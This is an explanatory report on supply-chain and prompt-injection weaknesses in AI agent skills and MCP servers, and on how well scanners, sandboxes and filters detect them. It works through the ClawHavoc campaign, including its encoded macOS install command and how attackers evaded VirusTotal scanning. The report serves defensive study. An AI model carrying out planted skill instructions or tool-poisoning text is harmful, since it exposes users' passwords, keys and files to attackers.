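# Where security weaknesses in AI agents appear and which tools can detect them

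## The parts of an agent and what each security tool reads

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Given a request in plain language, it can open files, run commands, query databases and send messages on the user's behalf. The agent runtime is the ordinary software around the model that loads instructions, calls the tools and runs the commands. OpenClaw and Claude Code are two examples.

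Most agents combine parts written by different authors. Users add instruction files, tool servers and software packages, mostly from registries, which are public catalogues where almost anyone can publish. Examples are npm for JavaScript packages, PyPI for Python packages and ClawHub for skills that OpenClaw can load. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites two crawls of one skill marketplace that found 15,082 entries in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later. A new part often runs with all the access the user has given the agent, so one bad part can expose every file and password the agent can reach. Scanners, sandboxes and filters are meant to prevent this, but each reads only certain parts of an agent at certain times.

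### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to add up the invoices in a folder and enter the total in the company's accounting system.

The first part of the runtime is the skill, a bundle of written instructions in a file named SKILL.md, sometimes with scripts and other files, that an agent loads to do a task. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, describes three stages of loading. At startup, the model receives the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). When the model picks a skill for the task, it receives the whole of SKILL.md. Scripts and reference files are loaded only if the task requires them. A skill may come from a stranger, who may have planted an instruction to download password-stealing software, as in the ClawHavoc campaign on ClawHub, or carelessly written a script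 that leaves a password where other programs can read it.

Planted instructions are closely related to prompt injection, in which a model receives text as data but follows it as an instruction. For example, an email might tell an agent to forward the whole inbox. Skills fit this definition less neatly because the runtime presents them as instructions from the start. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillsMetric* that runtimes typically insert SKILL.md as if the user had typed it, so text written by a stranger carries the user's authority.

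The agent needs a tool to reach the accounting system. Agents usually connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 and which SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* calls the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through this protocol. On request, it sends the runtime a manifest, which lists the tools with their names, descriptions and input formats. The runtime normally passes that list to the model. Whoever maintains the server writes the manifest. Its descriptions can carry prompt injection, an attack known as tool poisoning, and its labels can be wrong. In a post on such labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that a tool labelled "read-only" may delete files anyway. The manifest can also change after someone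 has checked it, which the July 2026 version of the standard allows (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026).

The skill next has the agent run a Python script that uses a PyPI package to extract text from PDF files. The package has its own maintainer, and it may depend on other packages by people neither the user nor the skill's author has heard of. According to *MalSkillBench* (2026), a malicious package usually acts when it is installed or imported, which here happens before the agent has read any invoices. A harmless package can also become harmful later. In their sample of 6,309 skills, Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 that declare a dependency on outside software. All but 41 of those left at least one dependency without a fixed version, so a bad new release could reach users without any change to the skill.

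Then the agent opens the invoices, using code written by the runtime's developers. A bug in that code could let a request reach files outside the folder. The invoices come from suppliers, and any of them may contain text meant to trick the model. Even without a bug or a trick, the permissions that let the agent open an invoice will often let it open the file next to it, which may hold access keys.

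Finally, the agent sends the total over the network. The company's administrators, if anyone, decide which destinations the agent may reach, and a rule that allows every destination also allows data theft. Model Context Protocol uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that make such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The invoice agent meets all three, though no single part of it does. Pandey and colleagues counted 628 skills that each meet all three on their own. A user can also create this combination without any of those skills by using other skills and servers together in one session.

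### Malice, mistakes and excess access

Attackers plant some of these weaknesses, and others are honest mistakes. In a third group, the part works as its author intended but has, or causes the agent to use, more access than the task needs. A registry should remove a malicious skill, while a developer can patch a bug and an administrator can narrow a permission. The evidence also differs for each kind of weakness, so a tool built to detect one may miss another.

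Classifying a skill as malicious requires evidence of intent. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted a skill as malicious only if it did something such as stealing credentials or running downloaded code, and its design pointed to deliberate abuse rather than a bug. They confirmed 157 malicious skills out of 98,380. These had an average of about four separate vulnerabilities each, which is hard to attribute to carelessness. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies the same distinction to individual patterns, classifying hidden instructions and deliberately obscured code as likely malice, and dependencies without fixed versions and excessive permissions as negligence.

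Excess access looks far more common than malice. *SkillScope* (2026) confirms excess access in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, nearly one in ten. The skill format does little to prevent it. Its allowed-tools field lists tools that the agent may use without asking, but in at least one major agent it doesn't block other tools. Of the 6,061 skills whose header Pandey and colleagues could parse, only 770 used the field, and in 59% of those, it understated what the skill could do.

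The same study scored each skill separately for intent and for exposure, which measures how much damage the skill's access could do. The scanner judged 338 of the 6,309 skills suspicious or malicious. It rated 1,621 as high or critical exposure, and 1,306 of these had a benign verdict. A perfect malware detector would correctly pass all 1,306, since nobody planted anything malicious in them. These results call for some caution because the scanner belongs to Metano Labs, where three of the five authors work, and no outside party has checked its labels. The team read in full 140 randomly chosen skills it had judged benign and found no missed threats, which puts the likely miss rate below about 2.1%.

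Scanners also raise false alarms. Chen and colleagues inspected the real skills that their scanner had scored as most dangerous and found that most were legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners and kits for authorised break-in tests. These tools need dangerous-looking commands to work.

### What the tools read, and when

| Tool family | What it reads | When |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirus and reputation services | Bundled files and web addresses, against records of known malware | At publication or before installation |
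| Static analysis | Code and text, by rules or patterns, without running anything | At publication or before installation |
| Semantic scanners | Instructions and declared capabilities, for their meaning, usually with a language model | At publication or before installation |
| Manifest scanners | Tool names, descriptions and input formats from an MCP server | When a user adds the server, and at any later check |
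| Sandboxes | What a program does in an isolated environment | During a trial run |
| System-call monitors | A program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a connection | While the program runs |
| Gateways | Tool calls that the runtime routes through a checkpoint | At each call |
| Network filters | Destinations and, where the filter can decrypt it, content | As data leaves |

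In every row, a tool can flag a problem only if the material it reads contains evidence of that problem when the tool reads it.

VirusTotal, the best-known antivirus service, submits files to about seventy antivirus engines. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes it as oriented to signatures and reputation, so it suits known malware. That covers much of the threat, since 609 of the 703 malicious skills from public repositories in *MalSkillBench* delivered conventional malware. But it doesn't suit a newly written English sentence that tells an agent to copy a key file, because there is no signature to match.

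Static analysis can flag new code if the code matches a suspicious pattern. Chen and colleagues combined five checks, including a search for dangerous commands and a data-flow check that follows information from a sensitive source, through an encoding step, to a network request. On their test skills, the combination flagged 93% of data-theft attacks and 42% of prompt injections, but none of the 11 skills that destroyed files. Those skills left a trace, an ordinary delete command, but legitimate clean-up scripts use the same command, so a rule against it would give reviewers too many false alarms. Detection therefore requires a trace, but a trace is not always enough. The percentages are rough because the counts are small (12 prompt injections, for instance) and the researchers made the malicious skills themselves.

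Semantic scanners try to supply the missing context. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to read a skill's files without running them and compare what they do with the skill's stated purpose. Reading a .env file, where developers often keep keys, fits a configuration manager but looks odd in an unrelated utility. Products often combine approaches. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) lists pattern rules, code inspection, data-flow analysis and an optional language-model review as components of Cisco's Skill Scanner. All of these methods examine only files, which do not establish whether an agent would ever reach the harmful path. *SkillSentry* (2026) argues for running skills because of this limit.

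In the same way, a manifest scanner reads the list that an MCP server sends. It can check the text that the model will receive, but not the program behind it. If the list later changes, the old scan does not cover the new version.

Sandboxes test software by running it instead of reading it. Liu and colleagues ran 4,287 suspicious skills in isolated containers, with a 60-second execution limit and fake keys as bait, and recorded network traffic, file access and system calls. A system-call monitor can also record system calls on a machine in normal use. It shows that a program opened a file and then a connection, but not why the model started the program.

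A trial run covers less of a skill than reading its files does. Pandey and colleagues found evidence in the files that half of their skills could run shell commands, but they recorded shell use in only 518 of the 6,309, about one in twelve, because a single session exercises few of a skill's paths. They also found a family of skills with a setup script that makes lasting changes to the agent's configuration, though no file in the skill mentions the script. The trial runs never started it. A tool that reads files could have examined the script, although their own static scanner had no check for it. Lan and Xiao (2026) argue in *Runtime Skill Audit* for tailoring trial runs to each skill, because other skills turn harmful only with particular requests, local files or sequences of steps.

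Static analysis, which reads a skill, and sandbox testing, which runs it, overlap little in what they find. In the Metano Labs data, static analysis flagged 303 skills as threats and the sandbox phase flagged 44, with 11 flagged by both. Neither method found more of every kind of problem. Static analysis found unvetted outside components in 703 skills, compared with one in the sandbox, but the sandbox found more cases of compromise spreading beyond the component where it began (730 skills, compared with 526).

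Gateways and network filters operate during real use and can block what passes through them. In the invoice example, a gateway would receive the name of the accounting tool and the figures that the agent passes to it. However, a script on the local machine can open its own connection, which bypasses the gateway unless an administrator has routed it through. A network filter on the only outbound route would catch that connection, but if the traffic is encrypted, the filter may be able to read little more than the destination. Model Context Protocol guidance is to rely on network controls or sandboxing, and explicitly not on the labels in a manifest, for a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data.

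### How to score a detector

Recall is the share of harmful items that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, which matters most to the person who reviews the alerts.

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad item above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the cut-off for raising an alarm, so a detector with a high AUROC can still have modest recall at a particular cut-off. Chen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.93, and their detector caught 62% of the malicious skills at the cut-off they chose.

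Recall and the false-positive rate do not determine precision by themselves. It also depends on the base rate, the share of bad items in everything the detector scans. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

In a hypothetical registry of 100,000 skills, 300 of them malicious, a scanner with 97% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would catch 291 of the malicious skills. It would also flag 1,994 of the 99,700 harmless ones, so about 13% of its 2,285 flags would be correct.

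The numbers are realistic. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 97% detection at a 2% false-positive rate for a sandbox-based detector. ClawHub's automated review classified 206 of the 67,453 skills in the dataset of Koc and colleagues as malicious, or 0.3%. Better recall would hardly help the reviewer, because precision would still be 13% with all 300 malicious skills caught. Lowering the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise precision to 59%, even with detection still at 97%.

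Test sets can hide this because they usually contain a far larger share of malicious items than a registry does. Lan and Xiao tested their method on 100 skills and report 90% accuracy, 88% recall and an 8% false-positive rate. Those figures imply that half the skills were malicious and that about 92% of the flags were correct. In the hypothetical registry, the same rates would give 264 correct flags and 7,976 false alarms, so about 3% of the flags would be correct.

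The base rate depends partly on what counts as malicious. Pandey and colleagues classed 5.4% of skills as suspicious or malicious, much higher than 0.3%. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly published as offensive security tools. If all of the 5.4% count as bad, the scanner with 97% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would be right in about 73% of its flags. A registry can't determine how precise its scanner is until it decides whether to host offensive security tools.

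One way to handle a low base rate is to run a fast detector first and a slower one only on what it flags. Liu and colleagues used pattern matching and a language model to narrow 98,380 skills to 4,287, then sandbox runs to narrow those to 762. Two researchers reviewed all 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 27 of the skills originally flagged. The other 94,093 skills never entered the sandbox, so a malicious skill that matched no pattern in the first stage could not be found later.

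## ClawHavoc: malicious instructions in published skills

In late January 2026, attackers began filling the ClawHub registry with skills whose setup instructions led people to install password-stealing software. The security company Koi named the campaign ClawHavoc. Most of these skills contained a few lines of plain English and a link to malware on another website, with no malware in the skill itself.

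Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and classified 341 as malicious, 335 of them part of ClawHavoc. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov ran the audit with the help of an OpenClaw agent and checked every finding himself. Koi published the names of all 341 skills so others can check them, but it did not estimate how many malicious skills the audit missed. By 16 February, Koi's count had risen to 824, but the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from 12% to about 8%.

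Another team found the campaign at about the same time. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) dates the first 28 malicious skills to 27–29 January and counts 386 by early February. Its author, whom Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* identifies as Paul McCarty, found the first one within a few minutes. Many of the harmful commands were in the first paragraph of SKILL.md. One account, hightower6eu, published 354 of the 386 skills, often as dozens of copies of one skill with random letters added to the name.

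That account's skills had almost 7,000 downloads. The number of victims is unknown, since people who download a skill may never follow its setup steps, and attackers can inflate download counts.

### From a setup step to stolen passwords

In a typical case, a user installs a skill that looks like a YouTube summariser or a cryptocurrency wallet tracker. The documentation looks professional, but under "Prerequisites" the attackers have written that the skill won't work without a utility called openclaw-agent.

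On Windows, the user downloads a ZIP file from GitHub, opens it with a password given in the instructions, and runs the program inside. Antivirus scanners can't inspect the archive without the password. According to Koi, the program can record keystrokes and capture any credentials on the machine, including those the agent uses.

In the macOS version, the user copies a command from a code-sharing site and pastes it into the Terminal. The command prints a harmless-looking web address as a decoy, then decodes base64 text (a reversible encoding) into a second command, which fetches a script from the attackers' server. The script downloads a program, removes the marker that makes macOS check downloaded files before they open, and runs the program.

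Koi identified the program as Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, login keys for remote servers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. OpenSourceMalware attributed a similar sample to a different family, NovaStealer, but both teams traced their samples to the same server.

Koi also found six malicious skills outside the main campaign. Three used the same trick with a fake "AuthTool". Two had working code for searching a prediction market, but one line, about 180 lines in, gave the attacker control of the computer whenever the user ran a search. The sixth was disguised as a weather tool and sent the agent's file of keys to an outside address. In the last three, the malicious part was in the code, where a code scanner could find it.

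### What the registry did

OpenSourceMalware contacted ClawHub's maintainers several times, but most of the skills were still online in early February. ClawHub later deleted several of the accounts, including hightower6eu. By 9 February it was also sending new skills to VirusTotal and blocking any that VirusTotal judged malicious. When OpenClaw announced the scanning, it acknowledged that virus signatures miss harmful instructions written in natural language.

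The attackers soon evaded the scans by moving the encoded command from the skills to an external website. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes 40 skills that did this. Each had one added line that sent the user to a polished imitation of an OpenClaw website, which contained the command. Vercel, which hosted the site, had taken it offline by 9 February.

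After skills were deleted from ClawHub, the maintainers left them in the project's public copy of the registry on GitHub. Anyone who cloned that copy received them.

### What each tool could see

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) traces one of hightower6eu's skills, a fake Yahoo Finance tool, from the registry to the malware. No antivirus engine flagged the skill's ZIP file, which held almost no code, but sixteen flagged the Mac malware it led to. Antivirus could therefore protect a user when the malware reached the computer, but it gave the registry no reason to reject the skill.

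VirusTotal also has a tool called Code Insight that uses a language model to read skills. It flagged the Yahoo Finance skill because the instructions made users download and run code from an untrusted source, a workflow that VirusTotal considers to be the malware itself.

Code scanners have the same problem as antivirus here because the skill contains no program to analyse. Rules that search text can do better. OpenSourceMalware considers the encoded commands in the early skills fairly easy to detect, because few legitimate skills decode a string and run the result. After the attackers moved the command to a website, only a request to install something remained in the skill.

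Legitimate skills can contain such requests too. *Agent Skills in the Wild* includes one with instructions to install a developer tool by downloading a script and running it with administrator rights. A rule against such steps would flag legitimate and malicious skills alike. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the download source is trustworthy, which the skill's own files can't establish.

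In response, Koi released Clawdex, a free tool that checks skills against a list of known malicious ones. The check is quick, but it misses a newly published copy of a malicious skill until someone adds that copy to the list.

The ClawHavoc setup instructions required a person to open a page and paste a command. A sandbox would record the malicious download only if a person or program carried out that step during the trial, so a test that ran only the skill's own scripts would not record it.

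A network filter could have helped on Macs without reading any skills. The command on the imitation website fetched its malware from the same server as the earlier skills, and OpenSourceMalware had already published that server's address. A company that blocked the address in early February would have stopped this later version. The block would fail as soon as the attackers changed servers. It also wouldn't stop the Windows download, which came from GitHub, a site most software companies can't block.

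### SkillScan's test of ordinary code scanners

*Agent Skills in the Wild* examines skills collected in December 2025, before ClawHavoc, from two marketplaces other than ClawHub. It introduces a scanner called SkillScan and compares it with three established code scanners.

SkillScan first searches a skill's code and text for suspicious patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs a script. It also runs LLM Guard, an open-source set of detectors for injected instructions, invisible characters and similar signs. If either finds something, a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads the whole skill and gives a verdict with a confidence score. A score of 0.6 is enough to confirm a problem, but overruling a pattern match requires 0.8. Of 31,132 skills, 12,847 reached the language model, and SkillScan flagged 8,126, or 26.1% of the total.

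To measure accuracy, two researchers labelled 200 skills without seeing SkillScan's results and judged 63 vulnerable. SkillScan caught 52 of the 63 and wrongly flagged 8 others, which gives 82.5% recall and 86.7% precision. The pattern search alone had higher recall (91.2%) and lower precision (71.4%), so the language model removed false alarms but also dismissed some real problems. The missed skills included some that described malicious actions in innocent-sounding words.

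The researchers then ran all four tools on 100 skills, half of them vulnerable:

| Tool | Precision | Recall, all vulnerabilities | Recall, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 91.2% | 58.0% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 87.4% | 64.0% | 0% |
| Snyk Code | 84.8% | 68.0% | 0% |
| SkillScan | 86.0% | 82.0% | 78.6% |

Bandit checks Python code, while Semgrep and Snyk Code cover many programming languages. None of the three treats sentences in SKILL.md as instructions that an agent will carry out. However, they matched or beat SkillScan at finding two ordinary code flaws, dependencies without fixed versions and code that unsafely loads stored data. A registry would detect more problems by running one of them alongside a semantic scanner than by running either alone.

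The exact percentages deserve little weight. According to another appendix, SkillScan was not benchmarked against these tools, apart from an informal trial on 50 skills. The precision figures are also hard to reconcile with the sample. Bandit's 58% recall means 29 correct flags out of 50, and no whole number of false alarms would then give 91.2% precision. The zeros are easier to believe because they follow from what the tools were built to read. Bandit also found none of the prompt injections in the informal trial, though it caught 62% of the code-level problems.

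### Snyk's audit

Snyk, which sells Snyk Code and products for protecting agents, audited published skills in early February. Its technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026), describes a scan of 3,984 skills, mostly from ClawHub. Snyk used mcp-scan, its free tool that combines language-model judges with fixed rules. The scan found at least one critical issue, meaning prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download, in 534 skills (13.4%).

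Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed 76 skills as malicious by hand, and eight of these were still available when their report came out. Koi had counted 341 malicious skills on nearly the same registry in about the same week. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged, so 76 is a minimum, and this probably explains more of the gap than any disagreement about the skills. Their suspicious-download detector alone flagged 10.9% of ClawHub's skills, close to the 12% that Koi called malicious.

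According to the report, the critical detectors had 90–100% recall on the confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 100 most popular skills from another marketplace, skills.sh. Both tests favored the scanner. The team drew its confirmed cases from skills the scanner had already flagged, so the recall figure excludes malicious skills that every detector missed. Popular skills are an easy test for false alarms, and zero in 100 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The researchers caution that the result holds only for their hand-picked test set.

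Snyk (2026) was less careful in publicizing the audit. It announced the results under a headline claiming prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads, but 1,467 is the number of skills with an issue of any severity, including skills that only read public web pages. The table in the same post puts prompt injection at 2.6% of ClawHub skills. The post also reports passwords or keys in the text of 10.9% of ClawHub skills, compared with 0.7% in the technical report.

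Snyk also uses "prompt injection" more broadly than SkillScan does, applying it to any deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose. In an example scan of a fake ClawHub tool, mcp-scan labelled the encoded Mac setup command as prompt injection, a suspicious download and malicious code. SkillScan has a separate supply-chain category for instructions that download and run a script. According to the technical report, 91% of the confirmed malicious skills used prompt injection in Snyk's broader sense, so many of them may have tried to trick only the user, not the model.

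### Why the published figures differ

Estimates of the share of skills that are dangerous range from under 2% to more than a third. The highest figure for malicious skills alone comes from the security company Bitdefender, as reported by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group.

| Source | Skills examined | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 3,984, mostly from ClawHub | Any security issue | 36.8% |
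| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 from two other marketplaces | At least one risky pattern | 26.1% |
| Bitdefender, via Unit 42 | OpenClaw skills from the first weeks | Malicious payload | about 17% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, mostly from ClawHub | At least one critical issue | 13.4% |
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 from ClawHub | Malicious | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 from ClawHub | Malicious | about 8% |
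| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 from two other marketplaces | High-severity pattern | 5.2% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, mostly from ClawHub | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 1.9% |

The largest differences come from what each team counted. A skill with a password left in its text is vulnerable, and one that reads public web pages is risky even if that is its whole purpose, but neither is malicious. Nearly half the skills that SkillScan flagged had only low-severity problems, such as dependencies without fixed versions.

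The researchers describe the 5.2% of skills with high-severity patterns as likely malicious, but they did not confirm that all of them are malware. They reviewed the 87 riskiest skills by hand and found clear signs of bad intent in 23.

The results also depend on when and where researchers looked. Koi and Snyk examined ClawHub at the height of an attack. *Agent Skills in the Wild* covered marketplaces with no known campaign of that size, and had to exclude 7,353 listings whose files had already disappeared, some perhaps because they were malicious. Liu and colleagues confirmed only 157 of 98,380 skills (0.16%) as malicious.

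Copies also inflate the counts. Without hightower6eu's skills, OpenSourceMalware's total would fall from 386 to 32. The copies do increase the danger to users, because a search is more likely to turn up a malicious skill. But the number of skills is a poor guide to the number of attackers, since seven accounts had published all 386.

How good a scanner appears depends on the assumed share of skills that are malicious. Suppose a scanner is right in about 13% of its flags when 0.3% of skills are malicious. The same scanner would be right in about 87% of its flags at 11.9%, the share Koi measured during the campaign.

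## Three scanners on the same 67,453 skills

ClawHub runs three scanners on the skills it publishes, so their results can be compared directly. Koc and colleagues released the results as of 31 May 2026 for the latest public version of 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, but all three flagged only 468.

The scanners disagree partly because they detect different kinds of risk, as Koc and colleagues conclude, but also for simpler reasons. One scanner flags far more skills than the other two, and its results for most of the malicious skills appear to be missing.

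### What each scanner reads

ClawHub computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the contents) for each skill and looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database. If there is no match, ClawHub uploads the whole skill for scanning, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). VirusTotal then runs its antivirus engines and Code Insight, the language model that reads skills.

A VirusTotal flag is not always evidence of malware or a bad reputation, although Koc and colleagues treat it that way. The sample rows on their dataset page include three skills that VirusTotal classes as suspicious although no antivirus engine flagged them. One removes backgrounds from images and has users run an installer from the web. All three flags probably came from Code Insight.

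The second scanner is ClawHub's own static analyser, which searches code and text for suspicious patterns. Its most common findings are dangerous ways of running commands (1,428 skills), code that reads credentials from the computer's settings (1,298), and keys or passwords left in the files (1,219).

The third scanner, SkillSpector, is an open-source tool from NVIDIA. Its README lists 64 patterns, from prompt injection to known malware signatures. SkillSpector first applies rules to all the files in a skill. An optional language model then evaluates context and intent and filters out false alarms. ClawHub uses both stages.

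SkillSpector gives a skill 50 points for each critical finding, 25 for high, 10 for medium and 5 for low, then multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts. A score above 50 means "do not install", and a score of 20 or less means "safe". In the sample rows, SkillSpector flags every skill that scores above 20, so one high-severity finding is enough. According to the README, any Python code that starts another program through the standard subprocess module counts as high severity, and many useful scripts do this. One flagged skill, a read-only risk checker for cryptocurrencies, scored 26, which is the score that two medium findings in a skill with executable scripts would produce.

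The registry's own verdict comes from a further step, ClawScan. OpenClaw describes it as an OpenAI Codex agent that receives the results of all three scanners and the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history, then classifies the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector's findings alone do not block a skill.

"Suspicious" here means someone should review the skill before trusting it. ClawScan gave that verdict to a Roku TV controller by a known OpenClaw maintainer because the skill can also take commands through Telegram, which its documentation does not make clear. "Malicious" also covers more than malware. One skill received that verdict for openly helping agents get past CAPTCHAs and bot detection.

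### How much the scanners agree

Of the 35,600 flagged skills, 29,153 (81.9%) were flagged by only one scanner, and for 26,527 of these it was SkillSpector. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills, while VirusTotal flagged 7.7% and the static analyser 6.6%, too few even combined to match most of SkillSpector's flags.

The picture is different from the other side. At least one other scanner shares 65% of VirusTotal's flags and 82% of the static analyser's.

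Koc and colleagues measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of skills that both scanners flag divided by the number that either flags. For VirusTotal and SkillSpector, it is 0.094. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal flagged, the index would be only 5,225 / 32,856, or about 0.16. If each scanner had flagged as many skills as it did, but at random, the index would be about 0.07.

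They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of skills on which two scanners give the same result, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if their flags were unrelated. VirusTotal and SkillSpector give the same result on 53.3% of skills, mostly because neither flags them. Chance alone would produce 51.1%, so kappa is 0.045, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

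Kappa therefore shows that the two scanners agree slightly more than chance would predict. Unequal flag counts also limit kappa, which could not exceed 0.16 with these totals. The table gives the limits for each pair, calculated from the number of skills each scanner flags.

| Pair | Both flag | Expected by chance | Most possible | Jaccard (maximum) | Kappa (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 2,545 | 5,225 | 0.094 (0.16) | 0.045 (0.16) |
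| Static analyser and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 2,160 | 4,434 | 0.104 (0.13) | 0.082 (0.14) |
| Static analyser and VirusTotal | 586 | 343 | 4,434 | 0.065 (0.85) | 0.054 (0.91) |

The static analyser and SkillSpector achieve about 59% of the agreement beyond chance that was possible for them, which makes sense because SkillSpector's first stage uses similar rules. The figure is 28% for VirusTotal and SkillSpector, and only 6% for the static analyser and VirusTotal. The claim that the scanners find different things is therefore strongest for the static analyser and VirusTotal, even though Koc and colleagues describe both as inspecting the same layer, the skill's contents.

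### Did SkillSpector scan the malicious skills?

The results also differ by ClawScan verdict:

| Verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flags | Static analyser flags | SkillSpector flags | No scanner flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

Koc and colleagues attribute the reversal in the last row to what each tool inspects. They say malware sits in bundled code, which antivirus engines scan, while SkillSpector assesses instructions and declared capabilities.

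This explanation has two problems. First, according to the README, SkillSpector's rules cover every file in a skill and include checks for malware. Second, even a scanner that could not recognise malware should flag some malicious skills for ordinary reasons, such as broad permissions. Yet SkillSpector flags only 14 of the 206 malicious skills, compared with about a third of clean ones.

More likely, SkillSpector has no results for most of them, and the dataset counts a missing result as "not flagged". Koc and colleagues report that 192 malicious skills have no SkillSpector issues, but a count of zero does not prove that SkillSpector scanned them. In one sample row on their dataset page, the static analyser has no result, yet the finding count is 0.

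The sample rows also suggest that SkillSpector never scanned the 192 malicious skills it left unflagged. It flagged 10 of the 24 skills in the sample, and 8 of the other 14 still have one or two minor issues. If it had scanned those 192, many of them should have minor issues too, but none does. The sample is small and may not be random, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance.

Koc and colleagues say that most malicious skills fall outside SkillSpector's "resolved" results, though they describe this as a matter of the tool's coverage. The dataset has 1,247 skills with no resolved SkillSpector result, so all 192 could be among them. ClawHub may have blocked some of these skills before it adopted SkillSpector. Anyone with the full dataset can check by looking up the SkillSpector status of the 206 malicious skills.

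Until someone does, we can't tell much from the 6.8% figure about how well SkillSpector detects malicious skills. It may have scanned all 206 and flagged 14, or scanned only 14 and flagged them all. The missing results hardly affect the overall overlap figures, because they make up less than 2% of the dataset.

VirusTotal's 72.8% is not a reliable measure of recall either. ClawScan receives VirusTotal's result before it decides, so it may have judged some skills malicious because VirusTotal flagged them. It may likewise have judged some skills suspicious because SkillSpector flagged them. However, a VirusTotal flag does not usually lead to a malicious verdict. Of its 5,225 flags, 150 are on skills that ClawScan judged malicious and 1,847 are on skills it judged clean.

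### Verdicts without human ground truth

GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts, and older OpenAI models produced the rest. Koc and colleagues call the labels a "silver standard", meaning they are useful but no person has confirmed them. People have independently verified some of the malicious skills, but the release does not include their labels.

ClawScan's model rated its own confidence as high for 87.1% of its verdicts. Some verdicts rest on very little evidence. In one sample row on Koc and colleagues' dataset page, ClawScan labeled a documentation skill clean, with low confidence, and noted that the skill's files were not in its workspace.

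The snapshot also leaves out skills that ClawHub had already removed from public view, so the 206 malicious skills are a poor sample of everything attackers have uploaded. They are also few enough that a change in moderation policy could alter the percentages.

All six authors work for organisations with a stake in the results, two for the OpenClaw Foundation and four for NVIDIA, but they state the limits of their labels plainly. Their main finding, that the scanners often disagree, doesn't depend on the verdicts, but their explanation of which scanner suits which threat does. Testing that explanation requires skills with labels from another source.

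### Tests on labelled skills

In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from public datasets. They manually checked the labels of skills collected from registries and excluded those whose intent was unclear. They kept the original labels for skills that other researchers had written as test cases.

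| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's static analyser | 7.4% | 0% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector with Qwen3.6 | 68.7% | 7.0% |
| SkillSpector with DeepSeek-V4 | 85.8% | 10.3% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |

These figures count a skill as caught only if the detector's result would block it, which for SkillSpector means a "do not install" recommendation. Even by that stricter standard, SkillSpector caught between half and nearly all of the malicious skills, so missing results are a better explanation for the 6.8% in the ClawHub data than an inability to flag malicious skills.

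ClawHub's static analyser, by contrast, blocked no benign skills, which makes it safe to use for automatic blocking, but it missed 820 of the 886 malicious ones. In 802 of those cases, either its rules did not cover the behaviour or the attack was written in plain English.

The best overall result came from skill-vetter, a skill that guides a coding agent through a security review of another skill. No registry in the study uses it. Its lead depended on the model used, and its false-positive rate rose to 30.8% with GPT-5.4.

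Detectors that used a language model often detected an attack but still passed the skill. Depending on the detector, 64% to 90% of misses happened because it rated the problem too low or dismissed it on review. In 92 cases, skill-vetter identified malicious instructions but passed the skill because it contained no code to carry them out. ClawHavoc's skills could pass for the same reason.

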